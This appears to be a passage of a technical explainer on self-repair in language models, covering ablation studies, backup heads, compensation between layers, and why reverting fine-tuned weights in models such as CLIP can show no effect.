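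Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation of why a network would contain such heads, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a running estimate of the answer, and many components reduce whatever error remains in it instead of relying on a particular output from an earlier layer. Several heads in different layers may then be able to do the same job.

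An early component writes a signal to the residual stream indicating that a name is needed. The first capable head to receive this signal supplies the name, and probably also writes a second signal indicating that the name has been supplied. Ablating that head removes the second signal but leaves the first, so a later capable head compensates by supplying the name.

Some evidence suggests that backup heads respond to the same signal as the name movers they replace. When Rushing and Nanda ran GPT-2 Small on more general text, the backup heads sometimes moved names with nothing ablated, so replacing the name movers isn't their only function. They also began moving names when they received the residual stream that normally goes into the name movers.

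Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. They added a head's output to that same head's input and ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium then had a smaller direct effect, and the effect shrank further as they added more of the output. This would happen if the output served as a mark that the head's job was already done.

In the same experiment, however, other heads did more when they received their own output, and some seemed to do a bit of both. The apparent lack of repair for previous-token and induction heads also counts against the hypothesis as a general account, as do jobs that take several heads working in sequence. On the task with the two names, for example, some heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and later layers can't easily repeat a process like that. Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative, and it may be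 true of only some heads.

The test that gave the backup heads the residual stream from an earlier layer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is equivalent to zeroing the output of every attention and MLP layer in between. That is a much more drastic change than removing three heads, so the backup heads might be responding to the unusual input as well as to a shared signal.

If the hypothesis is right and backup heads do useful work on other text, that would explain why training produces them. Otherwise they would seem to waste parameters, since a model in normal use never loses a component. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can manage without them, but they didn't test this.

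### Neighbouring layers that write against each other

If later components regularly cancel part of what earlier ones write, this should be visible in an ordinary forward pass, without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by measuring the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If each layer only added new information or reinforced what was there, the average should be around zero or higher.

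In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average similarity between the directions in which neighbouring layers wrote was about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. The opposition between neighbouring layers was strongest in the first two thirds of each network and seemed to come mainly from the MLP layers.

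If two neighbouring layers write vectors of the same length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. Such opposition is unlikely to arise by chance, because vectors in these models have thousands of entries, and two random vectors of that size are almost exactly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 8B, where vectors have 4,096 entries, even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from the average for random vectors. Real layers are less random, but when Patrawala and colleagues compared outputs drawn independently from what each layer really produces, a typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations out.

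Consistent opposition between neighbouring layers develops during pretraining. In the public checkpoints of OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training. By 21% it had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers. A fine-tuned model that shows this opposition therefore probably had it before fine-tuning.

Two layers can oppose each other without one responding to the other, since both might depend on something earlier in the stream. To test for a direct response, Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of a layer's contribution reached the next layer, from none to twice the normal amount. The more the next layer received, the more its output opposed that contribution, and the relationship was close to linear. This held at every layer where they had seen this opposition.

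When Patrawala and colleagues removed the contribution completely, the next layer could switch from opposing it to writing in the same direction, partly replacing it. This effect was strongest in earlier layers. Cancellation alone wouldn't explain it, because a component that only cancels should write nothing in that direction once there is nothing to cancel. The researchers caution that such a large change puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. The replacement may also come from a self-repair mechanism unrelated to the usual opposition.

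The cancelling is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to very small changes in its input along the fifty directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change completely, and 0.5, which adds half as much again.

Removing one unit of output along one of these directions causes no net loss after the next layer if the response is −1, because the cancellation disappears as well. If the response is 0.5, the loss is one and a half units. The same layer can therefore repair part of a loss and make another part worse. This is only a guide to real ablations, since the calculation assumes small changes and the fifty directions cover little more than 15% of the variance in the layer's output.

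Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several possible features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, the first layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might use the surrounding digits to remove those that don't fit. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with opposition being more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, and becoming more frequent further into a document.

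Normalization probably isn't the cause, since the pattern persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize at different points. Each layer receives its input at a standard length, so it can't adjust its output to the residual stream's real length and might add too much, which the next layer would then trim. But trimming wouldn't explain why layers cancel some directions and reinforce others.

It isn't known how much of the self-repair in ablation experiments comes from this opposition. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, and most of what one layer cancels may not affect the next token. The opposition is also strongest in early and middle layers, while most measurements of self-repair are from middle and late ones. Self-repair can occur without the opposition, because it occurs in GPT-2 Small, and GPT-2 is one of the two model families where Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition.

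## Whether a small ablation effect understates a component's role

Removing a head can lower the logit only slightly because a later component stops opposing the head or because a later component takes over from it. The small drop accurately measures what the head was contributing if the opposition stopped, but it leaves out most of what the head was doing if a backup took over.

### Two networks with the same ablation result

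Imagine two small networks, each with one head and one later component. The head writes h, which is 1 in normal use and 0 once someone ablates the head. The networks differ only in what the later component does:

- In the erasure network, it always writes −0.7h.
- In the backup network, it writes nothing while the head is working and 0.7 once the head is gone.

These are partial versions of the toy networks that McGrath and colleagues used, in which the compensation was complete.

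| | Erasure network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| Later component, head intact | −0.7 | 0 |
| Logit, head intact | 0.3 | 1 |
| Later component, head removed | 0 | 0.7 |
| Logit, head removed | 0 | 0.7 |
| Head's direct effect | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in the logit | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last three rows are identical, so we can't tell which network we have by measuring the direct effect, the total effect and the gap between them.

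In the erasure network, the head's net contribution is 0.3. The direct effect of 1 would overstate it, because everything the head adds triggers a subtraction, and the output never gains more than 0.3 from the head. In the backup network, the head supplies the entire intact logit of 1. The drop of 0.3 correctly measures how much worse the network does without the head, but it leaves out the other 0.7 that the head produced.

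In a real model, many other components add to the same logit, so we can't use the logit's overall value to distinguish the two cases. We have to look at the later component's own contribution before the ablation, which is −0.7 in one network and 0 in the other.

In real ablations, later components often both erase less and add new output. Suppose a layer has a direct effect of 2 logits and later components restore 1.4 of them, 1.0 from erasure that stopped and 0.4 from new output. Ablating the layer then lowers the logit by 0.6. The layer's net contribution in the intact model was 2 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the measured effect understates it by 0.4. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, the total effect should be close to the net contribution at layer 23, where nearly all the compensation was weakened erasure. It is more likely to be too low earlier in the network, where other attention layers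 took over.

Rushing and Nanda raise the same problem when they ask whether a head that has a high direct effect but is perfectly repaired is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. They think the uncertainty matters less for people who only want to list the components involved in a task. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and one that loses half its apparent effect may still stand out. But a completely repaired component won't stand out, and a borderline one can wrongly fall below the cut-off.

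### Preemption and the but-for test

Lawyers often decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. Ablation applies the same but-for test to a component. The test is known to have a weakness, which is that it can miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose a hospital runs on mains electricity and has a generator that starts only if the mains fail. Last night the mains powered the lights and the generator never ran. The lights would have stayed on without the mains, so under the but-for test the mains didn't keep them on.

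Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and so prevents another from producing it. The backup network has the same structure, except that its generator powers only 70% of the lights.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produced it in the intact model or to the circuits that compensate after an ablation. They suggest that the framework of actual causality, developed by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, may help, but they don't apply it. In the version of the definition that Halpern came to prefer, an event causes an outcome if both occurred and we can find some set of other variables with the following property: if we hold those variables at the values they actually had, changing the event changes the outcome. (A further condition keeps irrelevant events from counting as part of the cause.)

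The set may be empty, which gives the ordinary but-for test. In the hospital, we can instead hold the generator at its actual state, which was off. The lights then go out without the mains, so the mains supply was a cause after all.

The definition applies in the same way to the backup network. It needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, so let the outcome be a logit of at least 0.5. Removing the head leaves the logit at 0.7, so the head isn't a cause under the but-for test. If we hold the backup at its actual value of 0, removing the head lowers the logit to 0. The head therefore caused the outcome, and the backup didn't because it was contributing nothing.

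The erasure network is a harder case for the definition. The logit is 0.3 with the head and 0 without it, so it stays above −0.5 whether or not we remove the head. But the definition also lets us remove the head while holding the eraser at its actual value of −0.7. The logit then falls to −0.7, so the head counts as a cause of the logit's staying above −0.5. This credits the head with preventing a drop that only the eraser could have caused, even though the head itself had set off the eraser.

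To handle odd verdicts, Halpern's framework ranks imagined situations by how normal they are and discounts the abnormal ones. It isn't clear that this helps, because both imagined situations are abnormal. The erasure network never has its eraser at full strength with nothing to erase, and the backup network never has a silent backup with the head gone. We could declare silence the normal state of any component, but then we would be assuming the distinction that we wanted the framework to supply.

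The definition also classifies a component only as a cause or not a cause, whereas researchers usually want to know how large its effect is. Ablating a component measures its total effect if nothing else is held fixed, and its direct effect if every other component is. The component counts as a cause if either effect is nonzero, or if ablating it changes the outcome while some smaller group of components is held fixed. This standard is easy to meet when there are thousands of components from which to choose that group.

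So actual causality gives a good reason to hold a backup fixed when we want to know what produced the answer in the intact model, but it doesn't justify holding every later component fixed and treating the result as the head's true contribution. To decide which components to hold fixed, we first have to know whether each one was inactive or opposing the head before the ablation.

### Putting every ablation on one scale

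An ablation usually compares two states, with and without the component. This comparison can't show whether a later component responds in proportion to its input or switches on when that input disappears. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed a component's output in steps and measured the response at each step.

They gave four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) short factual statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. They kept only pairs where the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

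In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for more than half of the score. When they replaced the core's values with those from the partner statement, the score fell by 53–57%.

They then defined a dose, λ, for how much of the core's original signal remains. Let m be the midpoint of a core neuron's values on the two statements, and let Δ be its value on the partner statement minus its value on the statement being judged. The neuron's value at dose λ is:

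a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Suppose the neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner. Then m is 1 and Δ is −6. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 4, as in the intact model. A dose of 0 puts it at 1, where it favours neither answer. A dose of −1 puts it at −2, where it favours the wrong answer as strongly as it did the right one at 4.

Any ordinary ablation also has a place on this scale. If an ablation sets the neuron to a value v, the dose is:

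λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of 2(1 − 0)/−6, or about −0.33, which is past neutral and a third of the way towards the wrong answer.

Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. But the formula divides by Δ, so the dose can be far from 0 for a pair where the neuron's two values are close together. For example, if the values are 1.5 and 1.3 and the average over the whole set is 1, the dose is −4. The largest dose from mean ablation in the experiment had a magnitude of 5.1.

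Resample ablation from a similarly balanced set is even less predictable. The dose is near +1 when the replacement comes from a statement with the same answer, so almost nothing changes, and near −1 when the statement has the opposite answer, which reverses the signal. Researchers who use these methods don't choose the dose, and it varies between prompts.

### How later components respond to the dose

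For the later components, Ahmad and colleagues studied what they call directions. Most of these were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or MLP layers. Each direction writes a fixed vector at a varying strength. Before running any dose, they used only the weights to pick the directions whose vectors most strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "fake". Of these, 81 came after the core and could respond to it.

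At each dose, they replaced a direction's activation with the value it would have had on the partner statement under a matching dose, and recorded how far the score fell. They call this fall the direction's contribution, E. It is positive if the direction was helping the right answer and negative if it was working against it. Their proposed law is a straight line for each direction:

E(λ) = own + γ × λ

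Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction is called a counterweight if γ is negative, so that its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, so that its contribution falls with the core's.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

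These are the 68 directions said to follow the law, but the test checked only that the response had a slope, not that it was linear. A component that switched on suddenly between +1 and −1 could also pass. Better evidence for a gradual response comes from doses not used in the fit. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines' predictions were off by a median of 9% of each direction's range, and they explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variance.

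This is stronger evidence for a smooth response than for a straight one. The new doses lay between the old ones, and joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error. A curve through the three original points had even less error. The bend is small, though, and allowing for it barely changes the slopes. Beyond −1 the responses level off, and the straight line no longer fits well for most directions.

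The fits also don't fully rule out switches, because they use averages over hundreds of prompts. A component that switched on at a different dose on each prompt could have a fairly smooth average.

The next table gives values from the fitted lines for the counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues feature in each model, averaged over true and false statements:

| Model | Core intact (+1) | Core neutral (0) | Core reversed (−1) |
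|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.94 | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |

All four neurons oppose the right answer in the intact model. They still oppose it, though less, when the core is neutral, which is the closest of these settings to removing the core's signal. The compensation in that setting is entirely weakened opposition, as in the erasure network, so these neurons don't make the drop in the score understate the core's net contribution. Gemma's neuron clearly supports the right answer only once the core pushes toward the wrong one.

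Much of this opposition does not depend on the core. Qwen's neuron works against the right answer by 1.79 even when the core is neutral, so only about 39% of its intact contribution comes from the core. That is also the median share across the 47 directions where Ahmad and colleagues could measure it.

They found some further evidence that the slopes are a property of the network and not of this particular experiment. They compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which each direction reads the residual stream. Slopes tended to be steeper where the match was better, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, the match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it tracks a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well.

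### The same test on GPT-2 Small

The two-name task in GPT-2 Small was a useful check because other researchers had already identified the heads involved. Ahmad and colleagues used two name mover heads in layer 9 as the core and paired each sentence with a copy that swapped the names. Ten heads from the known circuit are in later layers, where the change can reach them.

Seven of the ten followed the law, this time with an added check that the response wasn't mainly curved. All seven had negative slopes. The layer-10 copy-suppression head had the steepest, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The lines also predicted the half-dose averages well, though the fit hadn't used them. Only two of the 40 were more than two standard errors off, both for the copy-suppression head.

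Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The response of the third, the other suppressing head, in layer 11, fell and then rose. This response also depended on the layer-10 suppressor, which was changing at the same time. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the layer-10 head together with the name movers, the layer-11 head's response became nearly linear, and its slope grew almost fourfold.

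Five of the seven heads are backup name movers, so at least some backups respond gradually when the original name movers' signal changes. But ten heads on one task are a small sample, and two backup name movers hardly responded.

### Opposition and backup can look the same

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the components that seem to repair a model were already opposing the removed signal, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. The copy-suppression head and the four neurons in the table fit this conclusion. A negative slope alone doesn't establish it, because the slope measures how a component's contribution changes, not whether that contribution was negative to begin with.

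Some of their counterweights support the right answer in the intact model. One direction in Mistral has an own value of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, which gives a contribution of about +0.22 with the core intact. In GPT-2 Small, one of the seven heads is the third of the original name movers. Its contribution rises when the other two lose their signal, but it already supports the same answer as they do in the intact model.

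A component can even have a negative slope and contribute nothing while the head is working. Suppose we replace the later component in the backup network with one that writes 0.7 − 0.7h. Like the original, it writes 0 when the head is working (h = 1) and 0.7 when the head is removed (h = 0). At half strength (h = 0.5) it writes 0.35, so it responds gradually instead of switching on.

We could describe this either as a constant opposition of −0.7h that happens to cancel a constant 0.7, or as a backup that fills in as the head weakens. A means-tested benefit works the same way. Someone without a job receives £700, and the benefit shrinks by 70p for every pound earned, so a job that pays £1,000 leaves them only £300 better off. The benefit can accurately be described as either a 70% tax on wages or a safety net.

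The arithmetic for the head is the same whichever description we choose. The intact logit is 1 and the later component contributes none of it, so a drop of 0.3 leaves out most of what the head supplied. One neuron in Mistral comes close to this case. Averaged over true and false statements, its fitted line gives a value of about 0.002 with the core intact and 0.095 with the core neutral.

We can tell from the slope whether a component responds gradually, but we need its contribution in the intact model to tell whether the total effect is too small. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence about the slopes, and for their strongest counterweights the intact contributions also support their conclusion. But they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out a component that activates only after an ablation.

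### One explanation or several

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that components already respond to one another with fixed strengths before any ablation. They are replying to Rushing and Nanda, who thought self-repair too noisy to have a single clear mechanism or to follow simple rules.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because a fixed slope describes how much a component responds, and different mechanisms can produce one. A copy-suppression head responds by changing where it attends, while an MLP neuron responds through its input weights. Nearly any smooth network would also respond in proportion to a small enough change. Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses stay roughly proportional even for large changes, all the way from the intact signal to its reverse.

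The dose scale might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. If resample ablation gives a different dose with every random replacement, the later components will respond by different amounts even if their slopes never change. But Rushing and Nanda worked with ordinary text, where a token has no natural true or false partner and no obvious scale on which to place the replacement. Ahmad and colleagues sketched an extension to more than two classes, in which each later component can receive its own dose, but didn't test it.

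Their main experiments also covered only one task across four models and measured only one token of the answer. The researchers chose directions with readable links to words about truth and falsity, which excluded any compensating neuron whose vector points at no recognizable word. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may therefore not hold for other components.

Normalization is another reason to doubt that one explanation covers everything. Rushing and Nanda attributed up to about 30% of self-repair to it, while Ahmad and colleagues found it could explain at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict.

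Ahmad and colleagues calculated how much a neuron's contribution would have changed if only the scale had changed. On true statements, Qwen's neuron contributed −2.86 in the intact model. At the strongest dose, well past a full reversal, normalization multiplied everything by 0.890 relative to the intact model. This alone would have changed the contribution by (0.890 − 1) × −2.86, or about +0.31. The observed change was +6.94, so rescaling explains at most 4.5% of it. That was the largest share among the three neurons they examined.

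Three differences keep this figure well below 30%:

- Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, but reversing a signal replaces one output with another, and at strong doses the replacement is larger than the original. In the Qwen example, the stream got longer.
- Rushing and Nanda recorded the correct token's whole logit, whereas Ahmad and colleagues recorded one neuron's effect on the difference between two answers, which gives rescaling much less to multiply.
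- The 4.5% is a share of the change in one neuron's contribution, not of a removed head's direct effect or of the self-repair as a whole.

Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't apply to experiments that delete a component. In those experiments, normalization is still a separate source of repair that doesn't depend on any later component opposing the one that was removed.

### Why models repair themselves

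Dropout can't be the general explanation, since the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without it and still compensated strongly. McGrath and colleagues report that its training also didn't use stochastic depth, a related technique that randomly skips whole layers.

They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, and they call this "natural dropout." If it does, self-repair could be useful during training even if it is never needed afterwards. They also mention superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, but they don't explain how it would lead to repair.

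The natural dropout conjecture best explains components that are inactive until another component fails, and there is little evidence that many such components exist. In the intact model, GPT-2 Small's backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, and the strongest counterweights are active. This doesn't refute the conjecture, since a component can have a regular function and still compensate when another is removed.

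Another possibility is that models have no repair function. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but became less sure when they found that normalization accounted for part of it. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and training did not optimize its behavior there. Some apparent repair may therefore be a side effect. Rushing and Nanda don't claim that all of it is, because normalization explains only part of it. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, repair would also be a side effect, in this case of many heads being able to do the same job.

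If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most compensating components, we don't need to explain why a model keeps backup components for damage it never suffers. The components would be in use on every prompt, and the repair would occur because they suppress the right answer less when ablation weakens the signal for it. We would still need to explain why training produces components that work against the right answer. Copy suppression offers one reason, since it keeps a model from being too confident that a word will repeat. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether erasure recalibrates predictions across a wider range of tokens, but they leave the question open.

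Whatever causes this seems to operate before instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the pretrained versions of their four models, and the same directions responded to the core in much the same way. In Gemma, for example, all 11 directions that opposed the right answer in both versions had switched to supporting it by the strongest dose.

Instruction tuning changed the sizes of these effects. Two Llama neurons that were weakly involved before tuning had a clear opposing effect afterwards. Mistral's task score grew about sevenfold, while the compensation grew by less. Across the doses, the compensating directions restored 24–25% of the lost score in the pretrained Mistral model but only 8–11% in the tuned one. The share restored also fell from 22–27% to 9–10% in Qwen and from 11–13% to 6–9% in Gemma.

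A fine-tuned model can therefore inherit its compensating components from pretraining. Reverting part of a weight update may trigger these components even if fine-tuning did nothing to prepare them for it. The size of their response should depend on how far the reversion shifts their input, which is one reason to revert an update in steps instead of all at once.

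## Why reverting changed weights can show no effect

Reversion usually disrupts a model less than ablation, because the component keeps running with its weights from before fine-tuning. Later layers can still respond to the change, so self-repair can affect reversion tests too. But a reversion can also leave the score unchanged for reasons unrelated to self-repair.

### What reversion leaves in place

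Suppose a component added 0.2 to the correct answer's logit before fine-tuning and adds 1.0 afterwards. A later unit cancels 70% of whatever the component writes:

| State | Component writes | Later unit writes | Net | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tuned | 1.0 | −0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Component reverted | 0.2 | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Component zero-ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The later unit offsets 70% of the direct loss in both tests. Reverting causes a smaller net loss than ablating because it keeps the 0.2 that the component wrote before fine-tuning. If the component had already written 0.9 before fine-tuning, reverting it would cause a net loss of only 0.03, while ablating it would still cause one of 0.30. The small effect of reverting would then be correct, since fine-tuning hardly changed the component. Reverting can also cause a larger loss than ablating. If the component had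 written −0.5 before fine-tuning, the net loss from reverting it would be 0.45.

Fine-tuning may also have changed the later unit, and reverting the component doesn't undo that. Suppose fine-tuning raised the component's output from 0.20 to 1.00 and the share that the unit cancels from 50% to 70%. The net output then rose from 0.10 to 0.30, an improvement of 0.20. Reverting only the component leaves 30% of 0.20, or 0.06, which is less than the pretrained model had. The reversion therefore lowers the net output by 0.24, more than the whole improvement. Grafting the component's changes onto the pretrained model gives 50% of 1.00, or 0.50, for a gain of 0.40, twice the improvement.

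### Loss from reverting and gain from grafting

A simple identity connects these two figures. Divide the weight update into a chosen set and the rest, and score four models:

- A is the pretrained model.
- B has only the chosen changes.
- C has all the changes except the chosen ones.
- D is the fully tuned model.

Reverting the chosen set costs D − C, and grafting it gains B − A. Adding and subtracting B − A gives:

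D − C = (B − A) + (D − C − B + A)

loss from reverting = gain from grafting + interaction

The interaction is how much more the chosen changes raise the score when the other changes are in place, and it is negative if they raise it less. In the last example, the loss of 0.24 equals the gain of 0.40 plus the interaction of −0.16. The identity holds for any score because it is only arithmetic. If reverting the chosen changes doesn't lower the score but grafting them raises it a lot, the interaction must be negative and as large as the gain.

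In the first version of the example, the later unit cancels 70% both before and after fine-tuning. Reverting the component causes a drop of 0.24 and grafting it causes a gain of 0.24, so the interaction is zero. If a later component responds in fixed proportion and fine-tuning didn't change it, it shrinks both figures equally, so we can't detect it by comparing them.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved the same identity for activation patching. They tested it on GPT-2 Small's task with the two names, using 1,000 pairs of sentences. Copying the output of a name mover head in layer 9 from a normal sentence into a run on a sentence with three unrelated names raised the score by 2.575. When they instead replaced that head's output in the normal run, the score fell by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. The head therefore looks about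 a ninth as important when it is removed as when it is patched in alone.

They also showed that the size of the interaction is limited by how much the component's output changes, how much everything that bypasses the component changes, and how sharply the score curves over the range of those changes. If the effects of the two changes add, the interaction is zero, however large the effects are. The same calculus applies to weights if the score is smooth, which accuracy is not.

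Interactions can also be positive. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied weights from instruction-tuned models into their pretrained versions. One of their tasks was to follow an instruction to answer in capital letters. Ablating a few attention heads in the middle layers badly damaged this ability, but restoring those heads alone in the pretrained model recovered little of it. The heads seem to pass on a signal that neurons in earlier layers have to supply. (An ablation can also remove what a head did before fine-tuning, so this isn't an exact case of the identity.)

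A negative interaction doesn't show which other component supplies the same thing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative interactions for four of GPT-2 Small's backup heads that behave much like name movers. For three of these heads, the effect changed by at most 0.02 once the name movers were gone, though we might expect the heads to matter more then.

### A null result in CLIP

Liao and colleagues compared reversions with grafts in CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest caption. They fine-tuned the last six layers of the image network on four datasets, and repeated one of these tests with a smaller network. The captions' positions stayed fixed throughout.

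The clearest null result came from Charts, a set of synthetic financial charts that show 13 concepts, such as a "double top". The pretrained model classified 13.59% of the 780 test charts correctly, and the tuned model 98.46%. Liao and colleagues reverted the attention heads' value and output weights, or VO weights, which determine what a head copies from one place to another. Accuracy stayed at 98.46%. In two other training runs, reverting these weights raised accuracy very slightly.

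Fine-tuning had put useful changes in the VO weights. With only those changes kept and all the others reverted, the model scored 82.18%, which is 81% of the improvement, even though fine-tuning had changed the combined value and output matrices by only about 1% of their size.

Liao and colleagues originally predicted that reverting the VO changes would lower accuracy by at most five points, and that keeping only those changes would recover at most a quarter of the improvement. The first prediction held in four of the five settings, but keeping only the VO changes recovered more than a quarter of the improvement in all five.

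Here are the five settings, in percentage points of accuracy. The last two columns follow from the reported figures by arithmetic:

| Setting | Pretrained | Tuned | Loss from reverting VO | Gain from VO alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 68.6 | −68.6 |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 99.0 | 1.5 | 11.1 | −9.6 |
| Satellite images | 47.0 | 97.7 | 1.0 | 44.1 | −43.1 |
| Aircraft | 31.1 | 74.3 | 6.1 | 18.5 | −12.4 |
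| Flowers, smaller network | 69.7 | 97.4 | 3.0 | 12.1 | −9.1 |

Reverting one set of changes gives the same model as grafting all the others, which helps explain the Charts result. The other changes include those to the MLP layers, which give 97.6% accuracy on their own. With the MLP changes in place, the VO changes could add almost nothing to the accuracy.

The reverse is nearly true, since reverting the MLP changes lowered the score by only 1.4 points. Reverting both groups would leave mainly the changes to the query and key weights, which score about 42% alone, and the changes to normalization, which recover nothing alone. It should therefore lower the score by around 56 points, compared with 1.4 for the MLP changes alone and 0 for the other group alone.

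The identity is only approximate here, because the reverted and grafted sets don't match exactly. Each attention layer adds a constant, called a bias, to its output. Liao and colleagues kept this bias at its tuned value both when they reverted VO and when they grafted it. To check how much the biases matter, they also grafted the VO weights with every bias at its pretrained value. Charts accuracy was then 81.92% instead of 82.18%, a difference of two images, so the biases can't explain a gap of 68.6 points.

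To test whether any equally large group of changes would do as well as VO, the researchers drew ten random sets for each setting. Each set had as many weights in every layer as VO has, which is a sixth of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices. They compared the sets by cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The VO weights beat all ten random sets in every setting. On Charts, the VO weights recovered 75% of the improvement in loss, compared with about 55% for the random sets. On Aircraft, the VO weights scored 49.3% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for the best random set.

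So the choice of weights matters, although the comparison matched only the number of changed weights, not the size of the changes. The random sets also did strikingly well. Six of them could cover all the changes to these matrices without overlapping, and at 55% each, their improvements would add up to more than three times the total. Five sixths of the update can therefore provide most of the loss improvement that the remaining sixth can provide. Sufficiency results, such as the tiny grafts Panigrahi and colleagues found in RoBERTa, are compatible with a lot of this redundancy.

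In a related experiment, Liao and colleagues made the same kind of edit in two models. They looked for directions in the VO changes that matched financial phrases, and removed 56 such directions from 41 heads of the fully tuned Charts model, which lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. A similar removal lowered accuracy by about 31 points in a model that had the VO changes but not the MLP changes. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect in either model. The comparison is rough because the two procedures weren't identical and both deleted some of what the heads wrote before fine-tuning, but details of the procedure are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

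Reverting changed weights can appear to have no effect, even when the same changes have a large effect on their own, for at least three reasons: the score is saturated, another update duplicates the reverted one, or later layers compensate. More than one of these can occur in the same experiment.

### A saturated score

Accuracy measures only whether the correct class scores highest, so it can stay the same when the margin shrinks, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest rival's. When Liao and colleagues reverted VO on Charts, the mean margin fell from 7.576 to 6.057, but accuracy didn't change. The mean margin also fell in the other four settings, by 0.98 to 2.94. The VO changes had been contributing to the tuned model's answers, but most answers had a large enough margin to stay correct without them.

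We expect reverting weights to lower accuracy more when the model decides more answers by a small margin. Aircraft fits this, since the tuned model gets only 74.3% of the images right and reverting VO lowers accuracy the most there. However, high accuracy doesn't guarantee a null result. The smaller network scored 97.4% on Flowers after tuning, and reverting its MLP changes still lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

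Liao and colleagues note that reverting VO on Charts didn't raise the cross-entropy loss either, and conclude that the contrast extends beyond accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because cross-entropy saturates too. With two classes, a margin of 7.576 gives a loss of about 0.0005, and a margin of 6.057 gives about 0.0023. The few images that the model gets badly wrong can easily add enough loss to obscure a real drop in margin.

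The gap between the two tests on Charts is much smaller in margin than in accuracy. In accuracy, reverting VO removes 0% of the improvement and grafting VO recovers 81%. The pretrained model gets 86% of the charts wrong, so its mean margin is almost certainly below zero. The improvement in margin is then at least 7.576. Reverting VO removes at most 20% of it, and grafting VO recovers 28%.

The contributions on Charts may come fairly close to adding up. Reverting the VO, query-key and MLP changes separately lowers the margin by 1.52, 0.95 and 5.08, or 7.55 in total. If the three groups contributed independently, this total would about equal the whole improvement. It falls somewhat short, by an amount that depends on how far below zero the pretrained model's margin was. The grafts also come fairly close to adding up, recovering 28%, 15% and 69% of the improvement in margin, or 112% in total.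 The contributions overlap somewhat, but far less than the accuracies suggest.

The choice of score can also hide a component in activation tests. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for the heads that matter on the two-name task in GPT-2 Small. When noise corrupted the prompts, scoring by the difference between the two names' logits identified the same layer-9 name mover that Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined, but scoring by the probability of the correct name did not.

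### A duplicated update

Two sets of changed weights may each carry much of the function without responding to one another. Suppose the pretrained model has a margin of −2 on some image, and fine-tuning produces two sets of changes that each add 5 directly to the margin. The tuned model's margin is 8:

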